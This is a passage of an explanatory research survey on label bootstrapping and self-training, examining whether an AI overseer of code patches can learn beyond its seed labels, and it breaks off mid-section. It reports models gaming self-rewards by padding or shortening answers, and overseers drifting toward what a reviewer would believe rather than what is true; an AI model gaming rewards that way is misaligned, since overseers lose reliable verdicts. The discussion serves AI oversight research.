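# Can label bootstrapping add judgement beyond its seed labels and the model's representation?

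## What label bootstrapping is and what it could mean to add judgement

Label bootstrapping is a method of training a model when trusted labels are scarce. People label some cases, the model learns from them and labels more, and the developers retrain it on its own labels, usually over several rounds. Engineers have used versions of the method since the 1960s, mostly because labelling is slow and expensive. AI safety researchers have taken it up because there are cases that nobody can label reliably, however much they spend.

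An overseer model judges the outputs or actions of other AI systems. Developers already use language models this way, for example to flag sessions in which an AI takes dangerous actions, as Martin and Roger (2026) note in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* Suppose an overseer must find flaws in code patches that other models write. Reviewers can check short patches, so they mark a few thousand of them as flawed or sound. The patches that matter most run across hundreds of files, and no reviewer can tell whether those are sound. The developers train the overseer on the short patches, let it label the long ones, and retrain it on the result, which gives them a verdict on every long patch. The dispute is over whether those verdicts can contain any judgement beyond what the reviewers' marks and the pretrained model together already contained.

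### The procedure

The reviewers' marks are the seed labels, the long patches are the unlabelled cases, and the labels that the overseer assigns to them are pseudo-labels. Self-training is the step in which the overseer learns from its own pseudo-labels. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, a survey of the field, give the standard loop:

1. Train a classifier on the seed labels.
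2. Run it on the unlabelled cases, recording a verdict and a confidence score for each.
3. Keep the verdicts whose confidence clears a threshold, and move those cases into the training set with their pseudo-labels.
4. Train a new classifier on seed labels and pseudo-labels together.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when no unlabelled cases remain or none clears the threshold.

In step 4 the new classifier h minimises the sum

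(1/m) Σ ℓ(h(x), y) + (γ/n) Σ ℓ(h(x), ỹ) + λ‖h‖²

The first term runs over the m seed cases with their human labels y, and the second over the n pseudo-labelled cases with the model's labels ỹ. The loss ℓ measures how far a prediction is from its label, and the last term penalises complicated classifiers. The designers set γ, the weight of the pseudo-labels. The second term doesn't distinguish correct pseudo-labels from wrong ones, so a mistake that gets through step 3 influences the next classifier in the same way as a correct label.

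That is one reason for the threshold. Another is that if a classifier labels everything in the first round and retrains on all of it, the new classifier will perform identically to the original, as Amini and colleagues put it. A drawback of a high threshold is that it relies on a confidence score the classifier learned from the same small set of seeds. The threshold may also matter less than one would expect from the textbook loop. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested the ingredients of such loops separately on language models in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. Keeping only the most confident predictions helped on one dataset after a single round, but over more rounds it did little better than keeping a random selection.

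Training on short patches in the hope of correct verdicts on long ones is a case of easy-to-hard generalization. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with unsupervised elicitation, which uses the hard cases without human labels. The patch overseer combines the two approaches by using labeled short patches and unlabeled long ones.

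### Early history

Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a machine that detects an unknown, fixed pattern occurring at random times. If a teacher confirms each detection, the machine converges to the optimal detector. Scudder then replaced the teacher with the machine's own output and showed that this version does not converge to the optimum but performs almost as well in any practical case. Both findings recur in the later argument about label bootstrapping.

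The best-known early success is on word meanings. In *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (1995), Yarowsky set out to sort 7,538 occurrences of the word "plant" into living plants and factories. He used two seed words, labelling the 82 occurrences near "life" as living plants and the 106 near "manufacturing" as factories, which left 98% unlabelled. A simple classifier then found other neighbouring words that separated the two groups, including "animal", "equipment" and "employee". It labelled the occurrences it could now classify with confidence and repeated the search. By the end, "plant growth", "car" and "union", which nobody had supplied, had replaced the seed words at the top of its list of clues.

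Across twelve ambiguous words, always guessing the more common meaning gives 63.9% accuracy. Yarowsky's loop reached 95.5% with seeds that a person had picked from a short list of candidate words. The same classifier trained on hand-labelled text reached 96.1%. A variant of the loop did better than the hand-trained classifier, at 96.5%, but it used an additional rule about documents that the hand-trained one lacked.

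Later work used neural networks as the classifier. In the basic version, the network's most confident class becomes the pseudo-label, and training treats it like a human label. With large language models, retraining isn't always needed. Canavan and colleagues use bootstrapped few-shot prompting, which adds the model's predictions from one round to the next round's prompt as worked examples and keeps the model's weights fixed. Shrivastava and colleagues needed at least two such rounds to see much improvement on grade-school mathematics.

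### What goes into the loop

To judge whether bootstrapping can add anything, we have to count everything the designers put in. Seed labels are the obvious input, and even a few can strongly affect the result. For the word "sake" (benefit or drink), Yarowsky's loop reached 59.6% accuracy with two seed words, below the 82.8% from always guessing the more common meaning. With seeds from dictionary definitions, it reached 95.8% on the same text. A language model usually also receives a prompt that describes the concept, which is human guidance even when an experiment uses no labels.

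The representation consists of the features a pretrained model computes from an input and the tendency they give it to favor some concepts over others. Yarowsky's classifier started with word positions and counts, while the patch overseer starts with what it learned from pretraining on vast amounts of code and prose, which may already include something close to "this code has a flaw".

The unlabelled cases add facts about the target domain, such as which words occur together or what long patches look like. According to *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006), they can help only if knowing how the cases are distributed gives information about how the labels depend on the cases. Otherwise, they don't improve accuracy and can lower it.

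Consistency rules are a source of information in bootstrapping that is easy to overlook. Yarowsky's rule was that a word tends to keep one meaning throughout a document, which held in 99.8% of the instances where he could check it. Daumé (2009), in *Cross-Task Knowledge-Constrained Self Training*, used stronger rules to train a model that finds names in sentences: every proper noun must belong to a name, and every name must sit inside a noun phrase. His first model had an F-score, a combined measure of misses and false alarms, of 50.8. He ran it on 8,936 new sentences, kept the 3,145 whose pseudo-labels obeyed the rules, and retrained, which raised the score to 58.9. In a later comparison over 35 training set-ups, with a different learner, the rule-checked version significantly beat plain self-training in 24 and never lost. But the gain does not come from relabelling alone, because the rules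 are human knowledge about grammar and he checked them against syntactic labels that people had written.

A consistency rule can even contain information about the true labels. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that the usual consistency check for one benchmark of common misconceptions groups answers by whether their *true* labels match. If one answer in a group is obviously false to the model, the rule then labels all the others correctly. Part of the apparent gain on that benchmark comes from these leaked labels.

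The designers' choice of algorithm determines whether pseudo-labels have any effect, even when the seeds, cases and pseudo-labels are the same. In the extreme case, given in *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning*, a learner that only minimises its number of errors is unchanged by retraining, because it makes no errors on labels it has just produced. A learner that is also trained to keep a wide margin between the classes will move its boundary away from the new points, into regions with few cases.

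Last, a loop can add computation. Martin and Roger ran a loop with no human labels in which the model reasoned at length about each case before giving a verdict. They then trained it to give that verdict immediately, in a single output token, and repeated the cycle five times. The classifier improved in every round and came close to one trained on golden labels, the correct labels that an experimenter holds. The model can learn from its own labels because they come from a slower and more accurate process than the one being trained. This explains why the loop helps even though it relabels the whole dataset each time, which should achieve nothing on the textbook account.

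"Bootstrapping" can also mean passing labels along a chain of ever larger models, where each model labels cases for the next. *Trust Functions* (2026) formalises a single link in such a chain. A weak teacher labels a case, and a trust function estimates the probability that the label is correct, without access to the true answer. This estimate plays the same role as the confidence threshold in step 3. However, each larger model brings its own representation, which is an additional input. Success along a chain, or in related weak-to-strong experiments, where a strong model learns from a weaker one's labels, therefore may not carry over to a model that relabels for itself.

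### Salience and simplicity

Sceptics say that bootstrapping can only amplify a concept that is already salient or simple for the model. Salience, which is different from simplicity, is how readily a model settles on a concept when the labels do little or nothing to force the choice. Canavan and colleagues used public statements labelled for both factual correctness and political leaning, with no correlation between the two labels. Their prompts specified factual correctness, but with nearly every method they tried, the model's verdicts followed political leaning more closely. Political leaning was therefore the more salient concept for that model on those statements.

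A concept is simple when a short rule picks it out. Suppose that every flawed patch among the seeds happens to lack a check on the length of its input. Both "lacks a length check" and "some input makes this program misbehave" then fit the seeds. The first is simpler because you can see it in the text, whereas the second requires tracing what the program does. A learner that favours short rules will therefore learn the first.

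A concept can be simple without being salient to a model. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes an algorithm that labels a dataset without any human labels, and gives the example of someone who happens to prefer poems about the sun. The algorithm does no better than chance at finding this simple preference, because nothing makes it stand out to the model as the standard for judging poems. A few seed labels would presumably be enough to identify the preference.

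### Three senses of "adding judgement"

In *sense 1*, adding judgement means giving correct verdicts on cases that no seed covered. For example, the overseer correctly flags a flaw spread over three files, although every seed was a short patch in one file. Ordinary supervised training also does this, so a fair test compares the bootstrapped model with one trained on the seeds alone and scores both on golden labels. Hardly anyone denies that bootstrapping can add judgement in this sense. Yarowsky's classifier started with 188 seeded occurrences and went on to label thousands of others, using clues it learned during bootstrapping.

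*Sense 2* is determining which concept the designers meant when several fit the seeds. The intended concept is the distinction they want, and a rival concept is any other that fits the seeds equally well but leads to different verdicts on other cases. For the overseer, the intended concept might be "this patch has a flaw" and a rival might be "a reviewer would object to this patch". The two agree on short patches, which reviewers judge well, but disagree on long ones. An accuracy score is informative about sense 2 only to the extent that the test includes cases where the concepts disagree.

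Martin and Roger saw something similar without any self-labelling. They trained a model on golden labels for cyber harm, with a prompt that specified cyber attacks, and it began to flag chemical harms and misinformation under the same prompt. Training had moved the model from the prompt's narrow concept to the wider concept "harmful". Further training on general instruction-following largely corrected this. This kind of ambiguity exists before the bootstrapping loop begins. Sceptics argue, on information grounds, that relabelling cannot remove it because the model's own labels provide no evidence of what the designers meant.

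*Sense 3* is gaining an ability or a distinction that the model lacked. For example, an overseer that could not follow data through forty files before bootstrapping can do so afterwards. Elicitation, by contrast, gets a model to use knowledge it already has. Sense 3 is the hardest to establish because a better score after training could result from either. Shrivastava and colleagues offer indirect evidence. When they enlarged the training set from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, fine-tuning on golden labels gained roughly ten percentage points, while their self-labelling methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed to near chance. They suggest that the model learns something new from the larger runs with golden labels. If so, their self-labelling methods had been eliciting existing knowledge rather than adding to it, though the collapse might also reflect an unstable training recipe.

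In practice, an overseer can add judgement in one sense but not in another. For example, it could learn to trace data through forty files, which is a gain in sense 3, and use that skill to predict more accurately what reviewers would object to, which is a failure in sense 2.

Much of the dispute comes from confusing these senses. Proponents cite rising accuracy on new cases (sense 1) to answer sceptics who asked how the loop knows which concept to apply (sense 2). Sceptics show that relabelling cannot settle the concept, then conclude that the model cannot improve on hard cases at all. Martin and Roger's five rounds without labels can be misread in both ways. They show a clear gain in sense 1 but little in sense 2, because the prompt stated the concept and the loop only had to apply it more reliably. The model could already reach the better verdicts by reasoning at length, so whether learning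 to reach them immediately counts as a new ability (sense 3) depends on how much one thinks computation can create.

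## The sceptical case from information: relabelling adds no evidence about which concept was meant

A model computes pseudo-labels from its seed labels, its representation and the unlabelled cases. On sense 2, the sceptics argue that anything pseudo-labels indicate about the designers' intention was therefore already in those inputs.

People who build self-training methods often concede a similar point. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) trains a model on problems it wrote itself, and lists as a limitation that the method can only amplify existing knowledge. The method checks whether answers agree with one another, so an error the model makes consistently still enters training. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) also grants that self-improvement cannot create information the model lacks, and connects this limit to the data processing inequality, a theorem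 of information theory.

### The data processing inequality

The theorem concerns mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures how much seeing Y tells us about X. Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare define it by comparing the joint distribution of X and Y with the distribution they would have if they were independent. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

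Suppose that Y depends on X, and that someone computes Z from Y, perhaps with some random noise, without looking at X again. Information theorists write this as X → Y → Z and call it a Markov chain. By the inequality,

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

so Z cannot reveal more about X than Y did. Xie, in *Lecture 4*, of a Duke University course on information theory, proves this by expanding what Y and Z together reveal about X in two ways:

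I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y)

I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

The term I(X; Z | Y) is the information Z adds about X once Y is known. It is zero because Z depends on X only through Y. Setting the two lines equal therefore gives I(X; Z) = I(X; Y) − I(X; Y | Z). The subtracted term is the information about X that the computation discarded. It cannot be negative, so I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

One of Xie's examples is a bent coin with an unknown chance of heads. Someone who tosses it 100 times and records only the number of heads keeps all the information the tosses contain about its bias, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. Recording only the first toss would lose most of that information. No calculation on the 100 tosses can produce more information about the bias than the tosses contain.

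### From the inequality to the intended concept

The proof holds for any X, so X can be the concept that the designers had in mind. The argument needs six symbols:

- C is the intended concept. It is uncertain to anyone who has only the model's inputs to go on.
- S is the seed labels, together with the prompt and any consistency rules the designers wrote.
- R is the representation.
- U is the unlabelled cases.
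- N is noise, meaning the random choices in training and sampling. It is independent of everything else.
- P is the pseudo-labels.

The derivation then takes four steps.

1. The model computes P as some function f(S, R, U, N). The intended concept C is not among the arguments of f.
2. Once S, R and U are fixed, any given set of pseudo-labels is therefore equally probable whichever concept the designers meant: p(P | C, S, R, U) = p(P | S, R, U).
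3. This makes P and C independent given S, R and U, so I(C; P | S, R, U) = 0.
4. Adding P to the inputs changes nothing: I(C; S, R, U, P) = I(C; S, R, U) + I(C; P | S, R, U) = I(C; S, R, U).

Someone who sees the inputs and the pseudo-labels knows no more about C than someone who sees only the inputs. More rounds don't help. The model computes the second round's pseudo-labels from S, R, U, the first round's pseudo-labels and fresh noise, so the same argument applies. It also applies to the finished overseer, which is another function of the same inputs.

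Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give the corresponding argument for language models that train on their own outputs. Their X is broader than C and stands for whatever makes answers to the task correct. They argue that random sampling does not add the missing information, because it produces varied outputs but noise unrelated to X gives no information about which ones to keep.

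The result holds only if nothing else affects P. If a developer runs five loops and keeps the one whose verdicts look best to her, P depends on her judgement, and through it on C. A test suite that rejects some pseudo-labels has a similar effect. Li and colleagues call such influences external signals. In their account, an external signal S* can raise the bound by I(X; S* | D), the information it provides about X beyond the data D.

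### Two concepts that fit the same 200 patches

In the patch overseer example, concept A is "the patch has a flaw" and concept B is "the patch looks flawed to a reviewer". The designers mean A. This pair closely resembles the central contrast in the Eliciting Latent Knowledge report, between reporting the truth and reporting what a person would believe. The seeds are 200 short patches, and A and B imply the same label for every one. The representation favours B by 3 to 1, perhaps because the pretraining text contained many more reviewers' comments than confirmed faults.

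Under Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the current odds of A against B by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the designers meant A, divided by its probability if they meant B. Each of the 200 seed labels was equally probable either way, so each ratio is 1, and so is their product. By step 2 of the derivation, the ratio for the whole set of 10,000 pseudo-labels is also 1, even if every pseudo-label on a disputed patch follows B.

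Now suppose the designers pick one long patch with a flaw that no reviewer would notice, so that A and B disagree about it. A security team spends a week on the patch and labels it by the concept the designers actually mean, which the team does correctly 95% of the time. The team labels it "flawed". The probability of that label was 0.95 if the designers meant A and 0.05 if they meant B, so the likelihood ratio is 19 in favour of A.

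| Evidence | Multiplies the odds for A by | Odds, A to B |
|---|---|---|
| Representation's leaning | starting point | 1 to 3 |
| 200 seeds on which A and B agree | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| 10,000 pseudo-labels | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| One 95% reliable label on a disputed patch | 19 | 19 to 3 |

Measured in bits, the comparison gives the same result. At odds of 3 to 1, an observer is missing 0.81 bits of information about which concept the designers meant. A label from the security team supplies 0.56 bits on average, and the pseudo-labels supply none. Fano's inequality, which Xie derives in the same lecture, gives the minimum error rate for a given amount of missing information. With two candidate concepts and 0.81 bits missing, every rule for choosing between them errs at least 25% of the time, provided the 3-to-1 odds are sound. Always picking B achieves that rate, so bootstrapping cannot improve on it.

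The label has to come from someone who can apply the intended concept to that patch. An ordinary reviewer would mark the patch as sound whether the designers meant A or B, so the reviewer's label has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no more evidence than a pseudo-label. This problem is most serious for label bootstrapping in AI safety, where few people, if any, can supply a label that separates A from B.

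### Counting one guess many times

Pseudo-labels repeat the model's own guess, so they add no evidence about which concept was meant. Suppose the model settles on B when the odds for B are 3:1, and labels ten disputed patches accordingly. A learner that treated each label as independent evidence with 95% reliability would multiply those odds by 19 ten times, raising them to about 18 trillion:1. The odds should stay at 3:1, because all ten labels follow from the one guess. If the model had guessed A, the same calculation would have made the learner nearly as certain of A.

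A similar error can destabilise training. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. The labels shifted as the model changed, and training increasingly rewarded agreement even when the answer was wrong and tended to collapse. When they instead computed the labels once, from the starting model, and kept them fixed, training was much more stable and performance was comparable. The fixed labels added no information about the right answers, but they prevented the model's growing agreement with itself from counting as further support for its answers.

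*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) argues that if one family of models supplies the proposals, the targets and the judgements, a rising score may reflect more internal agreement rather than more competence. For the patch overseer, a falling disagreement rate between rounds would therefore not be evidence that it had found concept A.

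Li and colleagues describe a judge model that drifted in this way. They asked it to infer the unstated standards in a conversation and decide whether a response met them, then repeatedly trained it on its own earlier outputs. It judged the same responses in every round, but accepted fewer each time and eventually rejected nearly all of them. Each round's critiques looked plausible when read alone.

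Li and colleagues claim that the inequality predicts exactly this drift, which is too strong. The inequality implies that information about the right standards cannot rise within the loop. It doesn't imply that the judge must lose information, and it gives no reason to expect a harsher judge rather than a more lenient one. They describe the case briefly, without figures, as part of ongoing work.

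Their remedy is to keep a reference fixed, for example by freezing the judge. Whether this adds information depends on where the judge came from. A judge with its own training data can add information about C that the loop lacked. A judge frozen from the same model can prevent losses, as the fixed labels did for Shafayat and colleagues, but it can't add information because it is a function of the loop's original inputs.

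### The inequality applied to self-evolving models

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply the inequality to "self-evolving" language models, which generate their own training questions as well as the answers. Let X be the capability the model is trying to acquire, M_t the model at round t, and D_t the data it generates in that round. They assume that

- the model generates D_t from M_t and random noise,
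- training produces M_{t+1} from M_t, D_t and random noise,
- the noise is independent of X, and neither step uses any other signal about X.

The inequality then gives

I(X; M_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; M_t)

Wang and colleagues call this result Generative Containment. It holds for every method of generating data and every training algorithm that meets the assumptions. They explicitly exempt signals from outside the loop, such as external data or a check against true answers, which break the assumptions and can add information about X. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) similarly treats writing questions, solving them and verifying the solutions as three transformations of the information in the pretrained weights. It notes that a loop can take in more information if its questions draw on an outside environment, such as a collection of documents.

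The experiments by Wang and colleagues show that this bound implies little about accuracy. In their main method, a Questioner model writes problems and a Solver model samples eight answers to each. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and the Solver gets a reward for matching it. The loop uses no true answers, yet average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 53.6% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 49.3% to 58.9% for one with 8 billion.

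The theorem implies that the model's information about X did not increase over those rounds, yet accuracy rose by roughly ten points. Both can be true because a model may contain information that its answers don't yet use. Part of the gain could also come from presenting answers in the expected format, and the averages don't separate this from better mathematics.

The method also weights examples and decides when to stop using a quantity that Wang and colleagues call learnable information gain. They train a small language model on the previous round's text and measure how much worse it predicts the new round's text than the old. Despite its name, this quantity measures how much the text has changed. A round of novel but wrong answers would score well on it, so a positive gain is compatible with Generative Containment. The gain is still useful for deciding when to stop. Using it this way on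 six other training runs raised the final model's average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, compared with 47.2% when the best round was picked using the test results.

One of those six runs used a plain version of the loop. Its accuracy peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to about 29% by round 15. This run scored answers against the true ones, which gave it an outside signal, so the Generative Containment theorem does not apply to it. The decline must have some other cause, and correct information was not enough to prevent it.

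### What the argument leaves open

The derivation is valid. If a model computes its pseudo-labels from S, R, U and independent noise, they add no evidence about which concept the designers meant, however many rounds it runs. The popular claim that bootstrapping cannot go beyond the seed labels and the model's representation is stronger than this, and it makes three errors, each of which proponents can use to argue their case.

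**The bound includes the unlabelled cases.** The full bound is

I(C; S, R, U) = I(C; S, R) + I(C; U | S, R)

and the slogan drops the last term. Suppose the long patches fall into two clearly separate groups, and that A divides them along this line while B cuts across it. If people form concepts that follow such divisions three times as often as concepts that cut across them, seeing the groups moves the odds from 1 to 3 to even. No one has labelled anything new. The step does rely on an assumption about how people form concepts, which the designers have to build into the learning algorithm, and it could be false for the concept they care about.

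Whether self-training helps can depend on how the unlabelled cases are distributed. *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* (2020) proves this for a linear classifier in the idealised case of unlimited unlabelled data. If the two classes run up to the boundary between them, following a bell curve cut in half at zero, training on pseudo-labels only rescales the original classifier, so its verdicts don't change. If a gap separates the classes and the noise is small enough relative to it, the same procedure improves the classifier.

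**A settled concept covers any number of cases.** Choosing between A and B takes at most one bit of information, and choosing among a million candidate concepts takes at most 20. The chosen concept then determines a verdict on every patch. An overseer that has settled on A could give 10,000 new correct verdicts without learning anything more about C, because the verdicts depend on the contents of the patches and on its ability to apply the concept. The bound therefore does not limit sense 1.

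The inequality also does not imply that S, R and U contain little information about C. If the representation had favoured A by 1,000 to 1, the loop would still have added no evidence about the intended concept, but little evidence would have been missing. How much is missing before the loop runs is an empirical question about particular models and concepts.

**The proof ignores limits on computation.** Mutual information counts as already known anything that could be worked out from the inputs, however long that would take. Zenil and colleagues accept the inequality as an upper limit, but point out that with finite resources, different representations and search procedures make different parts of the same information usable. Huang and colleagues similarly describe self-improvement as computational rather than statistical. Their example is finding a language model's most probable response,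 which is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently, although computing the probability of any given response is easy. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* cites one attempt to account for such limits, a measure called epiplexity, which counts only the information that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

In a standard example, decrypting a message creates no information about it in the theorem's sense, but a reader can use only the decrypted version. The blogger lydianottingham defends the theorem by noting that such examples bring in outside knowledge. Someone who tries every possible key needs to know what the language looks like to recognise the one output that isn't gibberish. This defence is fair, but it doesn't help the sceptic much, because a pretrained model already has that knowledge in R and lacks only the computation.

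The same is true of some long patches. The code and the rules of the programming language already determine whether any input makes the program misbehave, so a correct verdict adds zero bits of information for someone who has both and knows that the designers meant A. Reaching that verdict may still take more work than any reviewer can do.

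## The sceptical case from mechanism: self-training strengthens what the model already favours

The information argument limits what a loop can learn about the intended concept, but it does not predict which way the verdicts will move. Sceptics predict the direction by tracing how a round of self-training changes a model's probabilities. They find that it strengthens the answers the model already favours and the patterns it can fit most easily.

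### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues introduced the term *sharpening* for this process. They define a self-reward as a score for each possible response that is computed from the model alone, such as the model's confidence in the response or the grade it gives the response when asked. Sharpening is any process that makes the model more likely to give responses with a high self-reward. It makes the model more accurate only if those responses also tend to be right, which Huang and colleagues treat as something to check by experiment.

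Their simplest self-reward is the log-probability that the model already gives to the whole response. Rewarding this can change a model's answers because language models write one token at a time. Suppose a model starts a solution with method A 60% of the time and method B 40%. After A, no continuation has a probability above 30%, whereas after B, one continuation has a probability of 90%. The best complete solution by method A then has a probability of at most 18%, and the best one by method B has 36%. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, starts with A and so misses the most probable solution.

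Huang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest self-reward. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat greedy decoding. They also fine-tuned some of the models on the selected responses and again saw a clear improvement. This training uses the 50 samples per prompt once, so that a single sample is better afterwards.

Their proofs also require coverage, meaning that the starting model must already give enough probability to good responses. If the right response comes up once in a million samples, 50 samples will almost never include it. A reinforcement learning method that deliberately explores unusual responses can get around this requirement, but it still searches for the responses that the model's own score ranks highest, so it doesn't protect against a score that favours wrong ones.

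### Rewarding the majority answer

Many loops use agreement as the self-reward, as Wang and colleagues did for their Solver model. Each sampled answer earns 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 if it doesn't. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded answers more probable. Suppose the model currently gives answer y the probability p(y), and r(y) is the reward. In the standard formulation, training looks for new probabilities p′ that maximise

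Σ p′(y) r(y) − β Σ p′(y) log(p′(y)/p(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second measures how far p′ has moved from p, and β sets the penalty for moving. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each p′(y) is zero, where μ is a constant that keeps the probabilities summing to 1:

r(y) − β log(p′(y)/p(y)) − β − μ = 0

Solving for p′(y) gives

p′(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β), which is about 2.72 when β = 1. If a question has one right answer and one tempting wrong answer, two rounds have these effects on the probability of the right one:

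| Right answer at the start | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the lead | 60% | 80% | 92% |
| Behind | 40% | 20% | 8% |

Average accuracy can rise even though the formula contains no term for whether an answer is correct. Suppose the model gives the right answer 60% of the time on seven questions out of ten, and 40% of the time on the other three, where a wrong answer is more common. Average accuracy starts at 54%, rises to 62% after one round and 67% after two, and approaches 70% with further rounds. The model's most common answer to each question never changes.

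*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) turns this calculation into a theorem. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the unsupervised kind uses no ground-truth labels. The theorem assumes that the most common answer to a question stays the same throughout training and that every update makes a minimum amount of progress. Under these assumptions, the probability of that answer converges to 1. If each update reached the maximum derived above, the total probability of all other answers would eventually be multiplied by exp(−1/β) each round.

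They checked the theorem by training a model separately on each of four mathematics problems, with 1,024 samples per step. At the first step, the leading answer to each problem had 7% to 15% of the samples. After 50 steps, the same answers still led, with 98.5% to 99.8%. He and colleagues extend the analysis to self-rewards based on confidence, which similarly favour the model's initial preferences.

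### Rise and collapse

In longer runs on larger datasets, they found that accuracy first rises and then falls. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using majority votes among its own answers as labels. Early in training, on three sets of competition problems, it matched or beat a copy trained on correct labels. Later, its samples increasingly agreed with each other while their accuracy fell. He and colleagues tuned four training settings for each of five self-rewards, and nearly every configuration eventually got worse. Even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

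The self-rewards failed in different ways. One rewarded the total probability of a response, which shrinks with every additional token, so the model's answers became too short. Two others rewarded low average uncertainty per token. Repeated text is easy to predict, so the model padded its answers with repetition. In each case, the model learned a simple way to earn a high reward without answering correctly. Majority voting degraded more slowly, probably because it compares only final answers and ignores the wording.

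The theorem explains the rise in accuracy better than the collapse, which sharpening alone doesn't account for. If the leading answer never changed on any problem, accuracy would settle at the share of problems whose leading answer was right at the start. In a collapsed run, almost every sample agrees with a wrong majority answer, so right answers that once led must have been overtaken. The theorem treats each problem separately, but a model uses the same weights for all of them, so strengthening an answer to one problem can change the answers to others.

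He et al. conclude that the timing of collapse depends on the model's prior, meaning how well its confidence tracked correctness before training, and not on engineering choices. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a 1.5B model already fine-tuned on worked solutions was still stable at the end of the run. But their own tuning results show that engineering choices matter too. One batch size caused collapse within 20 steps. With 32 samples per problem, a run collapsed before step 180, whereas with eight it remained stable for a full pass through the data.

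The models' ranking by time to collapse stayed mostly the same across settings, and the models that lasted longest also gained most from training on golden labels. Time to collapse is therefore a useful measure of the starting model. Measuring it requires no golden labels, and across seven models it used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training with golden labels.

### Small datasets and wrong votes

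Some results from the same experiments are hard to explain by amplified errors alone. Over 600 steps, the model collapsed when it trained on 512 or more problems, but not when it trained on 32 or 128. He and colleagues suggest that with few problems the model mostly memorises the answers, without changing its general behaviour. In support of this, the model trained on 512 problems moved about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32.

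They then chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was wrong and more than 40% of samples gave that answer. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels was correct, but accuracy still rose on two sets of unseen competition problems.

A further experiment by He et al. suggests why. They trained separate copies of the model on 25 individual problems, with a confidence reward. In 22 cases, the copy only became more certain of its initial answer, right or wrong. Two copies changed from a wrong answer to the right one, and one changed from right to wrong. On the two problems that improved, greedy decoding was wrong before training, but the most confident sample was usually right. Copies trained on six other problems, where the most confident sample was mostly wrong, also learned to answer these two correctly.

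The wrong pseudo-labels cannot have taught the model the right answers. More plausibly, training made the model favour its high-confidence responses in general, which helped wherever confidence correlated with correctness. This fits the sceptics' account of the mechanism, but it also shows that amplifying an error on one problem need not make the model worse on others. This is limited reassurance about the patch overseer, because the developers also want it to judge the patches it mislabels during training.

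Another result is harder for the sceptics to explain. In the ten-question example above, accuracy could not exceed 70%, the share of questions on which the right answer led at the start. When He and colleagues tested this ceiling on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, two models exceeded it. A model with 1.5 billion parameters initially scored 37.3% by majority vote over 1,024 samples. After training on the same problems with majority votes as its only labels, it averaged 48.9% with single answers. A 7-billion-parameter model rose from 50.8% by voting to 68.1% with single answers.

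The most common answer must have changed on some problems, usually for the better. He and colleagues infer that the trained models can solve a broader range of problems. That does not follow, because the starting models may already have given the right answers some of the time, and a majority vote ignores minority answers. The test was also small, with only thirty problems. But the strict claim that self-training can only reproduce the starting model's most common answers is false for these two models.

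### Weak starting models

If the benefit depends on correct answers already being the most common, models that rarely find them should do badly. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues, 2025) compared four sizes of model on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Training with majority votes raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 58.2% to 73.6%, and training with correct labels raised it to 73.8%. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, majority votes reduced the score from 23.4% to zero, while correct labels raised it to 33.8%. Early in training, the small model's samples often contained no correct answer, so the votes produced wrong labels.

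Roy and colleagues largely fixed this by starting with easy problems and giving no reward unless at least two samples agreed. The small model then reached 32.8%, close to its result with golden labels. But its accuracy on a set of hard science questions still fell, from 28.8% to 22.7%.

A low starting score doesn't always mean that self-training will fail. One 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 3.8% on MATH-500 at first, and self-training with majority voting raised its score to 53.6%. Before this training, it could already solve 55.3% of a set of grade-school problems, so it probably knew more mathematics than its initial MATH-500 score reflected. It may, for instance, have failed to present its answers in the expected format. The outcome of self-training depends on how often the correct answer is the most common among the answers that the training loop can read.

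### Why repeated fitting favours simple patterns

The majority-vote calculation explains why salient answers grow stronger. The preference for simple answers comes from the fitting step. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, studied a learner that fits numerical labels with a penalty for complexity. They used self-distillation, training the learner on the original labels, then training a fresh copy on the first copy's predictions for the same cases, and so on.

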